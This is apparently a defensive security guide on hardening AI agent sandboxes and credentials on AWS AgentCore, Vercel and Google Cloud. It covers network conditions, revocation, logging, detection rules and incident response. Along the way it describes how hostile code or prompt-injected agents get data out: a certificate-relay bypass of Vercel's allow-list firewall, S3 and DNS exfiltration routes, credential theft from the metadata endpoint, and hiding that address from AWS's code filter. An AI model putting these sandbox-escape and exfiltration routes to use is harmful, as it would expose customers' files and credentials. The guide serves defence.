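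Gebala drew two other conclusions that are probably wrong. He thought Unit 42 might have tested Public mode by mistake, because he believed Sandbox mode was already closed when Unit 42's report came out. But according to BeyondTrust's dates, the fix came eight days after that report, and AWS had reproduced BeyondTrust's attack on Sandbox mode months earlier. Gebala also thought that stealing data through S3 would require a role with permission to use the attacker's bucket, but Sonrai did it without a role.

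#### What a configuration check can miss

AWS offers an automated rule, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, that flags every custom interpreter in Public or Sandbox mode and passes those in VPC mode. Its description doesn't mention a DNS firewall, so the rule would apparently pass the network that leaked in Gebala's test, even though it flags Sandbox mode, which blocked the same DNS lookups. A reviewer who uses the rule should check the DNS firewall and the endpoint policies separately.

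AWS's *Network architecture* notes that a DNS firewall doesn't stop a program from connecting directly to an IP address, since that requires no lookup. Such a connection would fail in Gebala's VPC, which had no internet route. A VPC with a route to the internet also needs rules that restrict the connections themselves.

If the spreadsheet company copies files into the interpreter, the programs don't need S3. The company can put the interpreter in a VPC with no S3 endpoint and no route to the internet, and use a DNS firewall to block outside names. This would close the storage and DNS routes described here but leave the output route open. The setup takes some work. Gebala's first three attempts to run code in VPC mode timed out, and the first problem was a missing rule allowing the interpreter to communicate with the VPC endpoints.

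### When a permitted server passes data on

Some sandboxes allow connections only to destinations on a list. Vercel's firewall can enforce such a list from outside the microVM. According to Tuttle, it reads the destination's name from the unencrypted start of a connection and normally lets permitted connections through without decrypting them. It also filters DNS lookups by the same list.

A permitted server can still pass data to someone else. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the AI security startup AIR found a way to make this happen.

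1. Code in the sandbox connects to a server on the list and presents a specially made digital certificate, a file normally used to prove identity.
2. The server's handling of the certificate causes it to send a request to the attacker's server.
3. That request carries the stolen information.

The sandbox never contacts the attacker's server, so the firewall detects only a permitted connection. The attack requires hostile code in the sandbox and a permitted server that reacts to the certificate in this way. AIR had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, but couldn't rule it out.

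Vercel told AIR that it needed time to work out a fix, and it still had no fix when Smalley's article appeared on 13 October 2026. Vercel also offers a `deny-all` mode, which blocks all outgoing connections and DNS lookups. That mode should stop the attack, because the code can't connect to a server to present the certificate. It suits a program that already has its files, but not one that must call a service while it runs.

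### Accepting requests only from the company's network

Even if a copy of the credentials gets out, the company can tell AWS to refuse requests from outside its network. When a request comes through a VPC endpoint, AWS records which VPC and endpoint it used, and a policy can check this information. The company could add the following statement to the role's permissions policy, with its own VPC's identifier:

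```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": { "aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-0a1b2c3d" },
    "BoolIfExists": { "aws:ViaAWSService": "false" }
  }
}
```

The statement denies a request only if both conditions match. The first matches any request that didn't come through an endpoint in the company's VPC, including one from the open internet. The second exempts requests that an AWS service makes on the role's behalf. For example, when S3 encrypts a new file, it may request a key from AWS's key service. AWS says S3 signs that request with the customer's credentials but sends it from outside the customer's network.

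If an attacker copies A's credentials and requests the June file from a computer at home, S3 denies the request, even though the credentials are valid and the role is allowed to read the file. The attacker can't fake the VPC's identifier, because AWS supplies it.

The condition also covers permissions that the role can't use from inside the VPC. If the interpreter's role can read the billing database but the VPC has no route to it, the condition stops anyone from using copied credentials to read the database from elsewhere. Removing the unused permission would be even better, but the condition protects the database if nobody notices that the role has it.

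Putting the same condition on the server's role also limits the pre-signed links the server creates. S3 applies the signer's permissions when someone uses a link, so a leaked link would fail outside the VPC.

#### Which sandboxes and services it covers

This condition suits AgentCore only in VPC mode. In the other two modes, Gebala notes, an interpreter runs in infrastructure that AWS manages, not in the company's VPC. The condition would therefore block the company's own programs as well as the thief. A company that stays in Sandbox mode has to rely more on a role with narrow permissions and on alerts when someone uses the credentials from an unexpected place.

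Administrators can also use the AWS conditions `bedrock-agentcore:subnets` and `bedrock-agentcore:securityGroups` to make staff deploy agents only in approved VPCs. These conditions don't limit where anyone can use an agent's credentials afterwards, though they are easy to mistake for conditions that do.

With the statement above, the VPC needs an endpoint for every AWS service the role calls. For requests sent over the internet, the company can instead use `aws:SourceIp` to list permitted addresses. AWS accepts only public addresses in this condition and omits the address from requests that come through a VPC endpoint. A company that uses both routes therefore has to combine the conditions, and AWS gives an example in its reference guide.

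Large companies may have too many VPCs to list. In August 2025, AWS (2025) introduced three conditions that match endpoints by account, by part of an organisation or by the whole organisation. AWS recommends the organisation-wide condition, `aws:VpceOrgID`, only if it supports every service the company wants to protect. For a wider range of services, AWS suggests the older conditions, which list specific VPCs or endpoints.

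The company also has to decide where to put the rule. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* suggests organisation-wide policies for both identities and resources. A rule on identities applies to the stolen credentials at every service they can call. A rule on the bucket protects the files whichever role's credentials leak, but it exempts requests from AWS services. If the role can use Athena, an outsider with its credentials could therefore have Athena read the bucket. The rule on identities prevents this by blocking the outsider's request to Athena. Where an exemption is too broad, AWS suggests naming the permitted services with `aws:CalledVia`.

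The company should test the statement with a spare agent before using it in production, because a service might make a necessary request from outside the VPC that the exemption does not cover.

### Credentials that require a private key

A network condition doesn't distinguish between microVMs in the same VPC. If all 400 customers' sessions share the VPC, credentials copied from A's session also work in B's. For some agents, Google Cloud offers a tighter restriction called proof of possession, which requires the agent to prove that it holds a particular private key, a secret number that it can use without revealing it.

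Google Cloud describes how an agent gets such a credential and uses it.

1. When a customer deploys the agent, Google gives it an identity and a certificate that is valid for 24 hours. Google renews the certificate automatically.
2. The agent requests an access token, and Google ties the token to that certificate.
3. When the agent calls a Google service, it presents the token over a connection in which both sides prove their identities with certificates. To do this, the agent needs the private key that matches its certificate.
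4. Google checks that the token belongs with the certificate and refuses the request if it doesn't.

According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, trying to use the token outside the agent's intended environment results in an error. Google calls stolen credentials "un-replayable" under this system, which is a fair description if only the token is copied.

Binding a token to a certificate protects it only if hostile code can't copy the certificate's private key. AWS's signatures also prove the sender has a secret key, but the metadata endpoint gives that key to any program in the microVM. Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security* says the agent's container receives the certificate. If code in the container can also read the private key, an attacker could copy the key, certificate and token and perhaps use them elsewhere until they expire. An operator should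 ask Google whether the key is readable there before relying on the binding.

When traffic passes through Agent Gateway, a checkpoint for agents' connections that is still in preview, the certificate check ends at the gateway. The Google service behind it therefore needs other evidence that the request comes from the agent. Google creates one signed proof when it gives the agent its identity and another for the request, then checks that the same private key produced both. Google's identity service manages this key, which should make it harder for code in the container to steal.

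#### What the binding leaves out

Google offers these identities for agents on Agent Runtime, Cloud Run and Gemini Enterprise. A sandbox elsewhere, or an agent that still uses an ordinary service account, doesn't get them automatically. Customers can also turn the protection off by setting `GOOGLE_API_PREVENT_AGENT_TOKEN_SHARING_FOR_GCP_SERVICES` to false, which lets agents share tokens. Google strongly discourages this, and a reviewer should check that nobody has done it.

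The binding covers tokens for Google Cloud services. To use an outside service such as GitHub, an agent may retrieve an API key or login token that works for whoever holds it. When a customer combines these identities with Agent Gateway and Gemini Enterprise, the gateway decrypts users' credentials and the agent never sees them, much as with a credential broker.

AWS gives AgentCore execution roles ordinary temporary credentials, so the spreadsheet company can't get this protection just by changing a role setting. For now, a network condition is the closest substitute.

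#### The same theft under each restriction

Suppose hostile code in A's session copies the credential that the agent uses to open files. The table compares what an attacker can do with that credential on AWS without a network condition, on AWS with one, and on Google Cloud with a token tied to a certificate.

| What the attacker tries | AWS credentials without a condition | AWS credentials with a network condition | Google token tied to a certificate |
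|---|---|---|---|
| Read A's files from inside A's session | Works | Works | Works |
| Use the copy in another agent's sandbox on the same network | Works | Works | Fails without the private key |
| Use the copy on a computer at home | Works | Fails | Fails without the private key |

The first row is the same in every case because the hostile code runs where the agent is supposed to run. It can send a request through the agent's own software library, so the request comes from the right network address or uses the right private key.

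If credentials work only from inside the sandbox, an attacker has to keep code running there and still needs a way to get the files out. This makes network restrictions more useful, because the attacker can no longer copy out a few short credentials and use them to download everything later from another machine. But an attacker who is also the agent's user may only have to ask the agent for the files and read its answer.

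## Short lifetimes, detection and revocation

A network condition limits where a stolen credential works, and the credential's expiry limits how long. The spreadsheet company can also try to detect the theft and cut off the role's access before then.

### How long the credentials last

AWS calls the credentials in an AgentCore microVM temporary, but its page on them doesn't give their lifetime, their refresh time or a setting for changing either. For roles in general, AWS gives a default lifetime of one hour and lets customers allow up to 12 hours. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* lists lifetimes from 15 minutes to 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours. These longer figures probably apply to credentials that AWS issues directly to users, not to roles.

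The customer's setting limits how long a session someone can request when assuming the role. AgentCore assumes the execution role itself, so the credentials' lifetime depends on what AgentCore requests, and lowering the limit may not shorten it. The company can find the actual lifetime by starting a test session and reading the expiry time returned with the credentials.

Refresh times are also uncertain. AgentCore may replace credentials shortly before they expire, as AWS does on EC2, but AWS doesn't confirm this on its page about AgentCore credentials.

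The company does control the lifetime of the narrowed credentials that its own server issues, and can make it as short as 15 minutes.

### Code that stays in the sandbox

Even though credentials expire, hostile code in the microVM can read each new set until the session ends or someone revokes the role's access.

The company can shorten sessions by changing two settings. According to AWS, customers can set both the idle timeout and the maximum lifetime of a Runtime session to between one minute and eight hours. The maximum lifetime is the more dependable limit. AWS's *Troubleshoot AgentCore Runtime* explains that AgentCore relies on the agent's program to report whether a session is idle, and keeps the session alive if the program reports that it is busy. Hostile code that controls the program, or a bug in how the program reports its status, can therefore keep a session open past the idle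 timeout. If the longest analysis takes 20 minutes, a maximum lifetime of 30 minutes would be reasonable.

Hostile code can also send each new set of credentials to an outside computer. The last set may then stay valid for almost a full credential lifetime after the microVM shuts down. With eight-hour sessions and one-hour credentials, a single injection could give an attacker access for nearly nine hours.

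### The exposure window

Suppose an attacker copies a credential once and uses it elsewhere. Let L be the credential's remaining lifetime, D the time the company takes to detect the theft, and R the time it takes to revoke access. The attacker can use the copy for

W = min(L, D + R)

If the attacker reads r files a second and the role can open N files, the number of files lost is

min(N, r × W)

The table assumes 100 files a second. The narrow role can open customer A's 1,000 files, and the broad role can open all 400,000.

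| Exposure window | Files lost with the narrow role | Files lost with the broad role |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 minutes | 1,000 | 18,000 |
| 15 minutes | 1,000 | 90,000 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 360,000 |
| About 67 minutes or more | 1,000 | 400,000 |

With the broad role, cutting the credential's lifetime from an hour to 15 minutes reduces the number of files the attacker can get from 360,000 to 90,000, which is still everything 90 customers have stored. To limit the loss to 1,000 files without narrowing the role, the company would have to detect the theft and revoke access within 10 seconds. Narrowing the role limits the loss to the same number even if nobody notices the theft.

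The speed is an assumption. At 10 files a second, a 15-minute credential would allow 9,000 reads. At 1,000 files a second, the attacker could copy the whole bucket in less than seven minutes. The limit set by the narrow role is the same at any speed.

Detection shortens an attacker's access only if revocation takes effect before the credential expires. Suppose an alert takes 5 minutes to appear, an engineer takes 10 minutes to check it, and revocation takes 3 minutes to work. A 15-minute credential would expire before those 18 minutes were up. With a one-hour credential, the company would cut the attacker off after 108,000 files.

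A short credential lifetime also does little against permissions that can do harm in a single use. An attacker needs only one request to read a stored password or plant a false entry in an agent's memory.

### Revoking credentials by issue time

A thief can sign requests with temporary AWS credentials until they expire, but AWS checks the role's permissions on every request, so a new denial also applies to credentials it has already issued. This is why AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that they remain valid until they expire and "cannot be revoked", while AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains how to revoke them.

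AWS's console has a "Revoke active sessions" button that adds a policy to the role, with a statement like this one:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "DateLessThan": { "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-12-04T14:30:00Z" }
  }
}
```

The statement denies every request signed with credentials that AWS created before 14:30. Credentials created later still work, so the agent can resume once it has a new set. The person responding needs permission to add a policy to the role (`iam:PutRolePolicy`), and the company should arrange that permission before an incident.

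Removing permissions from the role's policy may not end access if the bucket's own policy also grants it, so the responder should use an explicit denial.

The company has to both stop the microVM and revoke its credentials. Stopping the microVM doesn't cancel copied credentials, because S3 doesn't check whether the microVM is still running. If the company only revokes the credentials, hostile code in the microVM can collect the next set and continue.

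#### Effects on other sessions

The denial applies to every session of the role, including those that AWS services created. If all 400 customers' sessions share one role, they all lose access at once, and users may lose unsaved work.

Existing sessions may not recover immediately after their credentials are revoked. AWS's command-line tool, for example, keeps using its saved credentials until they expire unless somebody deletes them. The company should test whether AgentCore replaces revoked credentials promptly or waits for the next scheduled refresh. If it waits, existing sessions might be unable to open files for much of an hour.

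The company can deny access more selectively if it can identify the stolen session. A policy can match the session's name or its "source identity", a label that the program assuming the role can set. Nobody can change the source identity afterwards, and it stays attached if the session assumes another role, although the session name can change at that point.

This works well for the narrowed credentials that the company's server issues. The server can include the customer number and a random ID in the source identity, so a responder can block one of A's sessions without interrupting anyone else. AgentCore assumes the execution role itself, so the company can't choose these labels for the credentials at the metadata endpoint.

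#### Delay

A new policy takes time to reach all of AWS's systems. AWS's estimates vary from "several seconds or longer" to a few minutes. The console button sets the cutoff about 30 seconds in the future so that credentials issued while the policy spreads are also covered. A responder should wait at least that long before starting new sessions, or the new credentials may fail as well.

In *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency*, Agavriloae measured a delay of about four seconds before a denial takes effect. An attacker copying 100 files a second could take another 400 in that time, which hardly matters after a long theft. The greater danger is that an attacker who can change the identity's permissions may notice the denial and delete it during the delay. Agavriloae recommends applying an organisation-wide denial first, because the attacker can't remove it.

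Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* points out that the attacker needs "the right starting permissions" for this. A role that can only open files can't delete its own policies, so an ordinary denial should be enough for the spreadsheet agent.

### What the logs record

CloudTrail, AWS's service for logging requests in a customer's account, separates management events from data events. Management events mostly concern creating and changing resources, and data events concern operations on or in those resources. CloudTrail doesn't log data events unless the customer turns on that logging, and AWS's *Logging data events* says it costs extra.

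According to BeyondTrust, CloudTrail records by default when someone creates a sandbox and passes it a role, but not the calls an attacker would use to get credentials from an existing sandbox, such as running a command on an agent, submitting code to an interpreter or controlling a browser. AWS lists agent invocations and commands among the calls that CloudTrail records, but its security guidance for Runtime doesn't mention that customers have to turn on data events for them, so a reader could easily think the default log is enough.

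Reading a file in S3 is also a data event, so with the default settings an attacker could copy all 400,000 files without CloudTrail recording the reads. The company should turn on data event logging for the `sales-files` bucket before it works on more sophisticated detection. It can limit the logging to particular buckets and operations to control the cost.

#### What ran inside the sandbox

Data events record who used a sandbox, when, and from what network address, but not what they ran there. Customers have to get that from other logs, whose coverage varies by component.

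| Component | Calls from outside | Activity inside |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime and Harness | Data events, off by default | AWS logs single commands by default, but programs that the agent starts itself need separate logging |
| Code Interpreter | Data events, off by default | Submitted code and its output, if the customer sets up log delivery |
| Browser | Data events, off by default | AWS provides only session information, not what happened in the browser |

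For Runtime and Harness, the text of each command goes to CloudWatch, AWS's service for logs and performance data. An investigator can match the request ID there with the one in CloudTrail to find out who ran which command.

A Code Interpreter's logs can themselves expose credentials. In BeyondTrust's test, a log entry contained the submitted code and the credentials it printed. Sumo Logic's sample log also includes the code's output. Anyone who can read such a log may be able to use the credentials until they expire, and may also see customers' data. The company should therefore restrict access to the logs.

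Two smaller logging gaps are easy to overlook. CloudTrail has separate event types for AWS's ready-made interpreter and for custom ones, and BeyondTrust's suggested settings cover only the custom type. For calls through AgentCore Gateway, AWS removes the contents of requests and replies from the logged events, according to its *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events*. A company that uses fixed functions should therefore have each function record its own parameters.

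CloudTrail doesn't record credential reads from the metadata endpoint, and the company's network traffic logs don't show them either. BeyondTrust suggests searching the command log for the metadata address. This catches a direct attempt, but an attacker can hide the address the way Sonrai Security hid it from AWS's code filter.

#### Why the theft looks like the agent

When someone uses a credential stolen from an agent, CloudTrail records the agent's role, just as it would if the agent had made the request. The source address, the software that sent the request and the access key ID may still reveal the difference.

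Usuda (2026), in *[Update] Amazon GuardDuty Can Now Detect Misuse of Leaked Amazon ECS Credentials*, tested this by copying credentials out of an ECS container and using them elsewhere. The log showed requests under the same role from two addresses, one in AWS's Tokyo region and one outside AWS. The outside requests came from a Mac three or four minutes after the others. Comparing addresses wouldn't have helped if hostile code had used the credentials inside the container.

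### Alerts for stolen credentials

#### A service the role hasn't used before

Elastic, whose software searches security logs, published a detection rule in July 2026. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* (2026) raises an alert when all of these are true:

- the role's name begins with `AgentCore-` or contains `BedrockAgentCore`;
- the role makes a successful request to an AWS service;
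- the service isn't one of nine that Elastic expects agents to use;
- the role hasn't used that service in the past seven days.

The rule would be useful for an agent that only calls language models, because the company would want to know if the agent's role suddenly listed the account's EC2 instances, as Sonrai did with stolen credentials. But it would probably miss the theft of the spreadsheet company's files. That agent's role opens files in S3 every day, so another 400,000 reads wouldn't count as using a new service. The rule could also raise a false alarm the first time a role legitimately uses S3, even though AWS's own sample policy for AgentCore grants that access.

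The nine expected services include AgentCore itself and the store for container images. The rule could therefore miss much of what Unit 42 said an attacker could do to other agents.

Despite its title, the rule doesn't check whether a request came from outside the runtime. It can catch hostile code inside the microVM that tries a new service, but it misses requests from outside to a familiar one. It also ignores failed requests, and its name filter excludes custom roles with ordinary names such as `sales-agent`. The company can and should change that filter.

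The rule runs every five minutes. Even if the next run detected the theft, an attacker reading 100 files a second could have copied up to 30,000 files before the alert, plus more while CloudTrail delivered the log.

Another Elastic rule checks prompts for attempts to obtain credentials or reach the metadata service. The detection.fyi entry *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Targeting Credentials or Instance Metadata* warns that security tests and legitimate discussion of the metadata service can also trigger the rule. It is unlikely to catch an attacker who only wants B's sales file, because that attacker has no reason to mention credentials or the metadata service.

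#### A request to the metadata server

Google Cloud's rule for AI agents detects the earlier step, when an agent tries to fetch a token from the metadata server. It could therefore warn an operator before anyone uses the token, which Elastic's rule can't do.

The alert names the agent and links to the log entry that triggered it, which gives an investigator a starting point, but it doesn't show what happened to the token after the fetch. Since the rule works from logs, it presumably misses a fetch that leaves no entry. It also can't detect hostile code copying a token from memory after the agent's own library fetched it normally. Because the alert's default severity is low, a busy team may not look at it until after the token has expired.

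#### Use outside the expected machine

GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, raises alerts when credentials made for one machine appear somewhere unexpected. These alerts are the closest to what the company needs, but AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* lists EC2 instances, Lambda functions and ECS tasks as credential sources, not AgentCore microVMs. AWS added ECS only in July 2026, so it may extend the alerts again, but for now a customer shouldn't assume that they cover an AgentCore role.

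In Usuda's ECS test, GuardDuty raised the alert even though both outside requests had failed. Elastic's rule would not have flagged those requests. GuardDuty's AI investigation tool then took about six minutes to produce a report. That is quick for an investigation, but an attacker could copy 36,000 files in that time at the assumed speed.

These alerts have other limits:

- The alerts for use inside AWS look for a different AWS account. An attacker who uses the credentials on another machine in the company's own account may not trigger one.
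- If the same outside machine keeps using the credentials, GuardDuty comes to treat this as normal and stops raising alerts about it. A patient thief could benefit if nobody acts on the first alert.
- Hostile code that uses the credentials inside the original machine doesn't trigger them.

GuardDuty also monitors for unusual behaviour by any role, which could include an AgentCore role. AWS says its alert for unusual data collection covers only management operations, such as copying a database snapshot. Reading files is not a management operation, so the alert would not detect mass copying from S3.

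#### An alert for the spreadsheet company

The company can base detection on details of its own system that a general rule can't include. If its server gives each session credentials labelled with a customer number, a program can compare that label with the customer number at the start of each requested file's name. A request for one customer's file with another customer's label is almost certainly an error or an attack, whatever address it comes from. This check requires logs of S3 data events, including failed requests.

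The company could also set an alarm for sessions that read far more files than usual. If most analyses open fewer than 20 files, an alarm at 200 would still be useful with the broad role. With the narrow role, the attacker would probably finish before anyone could respond, but the company would at least know which customer to tell.

If the role works only from the company's VPC, a denied request from elsewhere is an especially useful warning, because someone probably has a copy of the credentials but has failed to use them from there.

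### Responding to a theft

The following order assumes that all the agent's users share one role and that the company will accept an interruption to stop the theft.

1. Identify the role, the access key ID and the agent they belong to. AWS (2026) also advises noting which API call the credentials made. Don't wait for a full explanation, because every minute could cost another 6,000 files.
2. Deny the role all actions. AWS has a ready-made policy for this, `AWSDenyAll`. Unlike a denial by issue time, it also blocks any new credentials that hostile code collects from the metadata endpoint. If the role can change permissions, apply an organisation-wide denial first. If the stolen credentials have their own source identity, it may be enough to deny that one session.
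3. Close the way in. Depending on the attack, this could mean blocking a user, removing a malicious file or package, or withdrawing an employee's permission to run commands. Otherwise the attacker may simply start another session.
4. Save any evidence that exists only in the microVM, then stop every session that may contain the hostile code. On Runtime, the call is `StopRuntimeSession`. AWS destroys the microVM's memory when the session ends, but waiting gives the code more time to send out files it has already opened. If those files are sensitive, stopping the session should come first.
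5. Look for access that survives the denial. The attacker may have used the role to assume another role, create a long-term key or read stored secrets. Denying the first role doesn't cancel any of these. Replace exposed keys, and revoke the sessions of any other role involved.
6. Remove what the attacker left behind. Check agent memories, persistent session storage and any files the role could overwrite, and restore damaged files from a copy made before the attack.
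7. Replace the full denial with one based on issue time, with a cutoff after the last hostile session stopped. Wait for the new policy to take effect before removing the old one. Then start the repaired agent with new session IDs, because existing sessions keep running the old code. An older agent may also need an update to require version 2 of the metadata service. Since 30 June 2026, AWS has rejected calls to any runtime without that setting, which closes the gap it had left for older agents in February.
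8. Work out which data the attacker could have taken, starting from the earliest time the hostile code could have run and not from the first alert. If the company didn't log file reads, it should assume that the attacker copied every file the role could open. With the narrow role, it has to notify customer A. With the broad role, it may have to notify all 400 customers.
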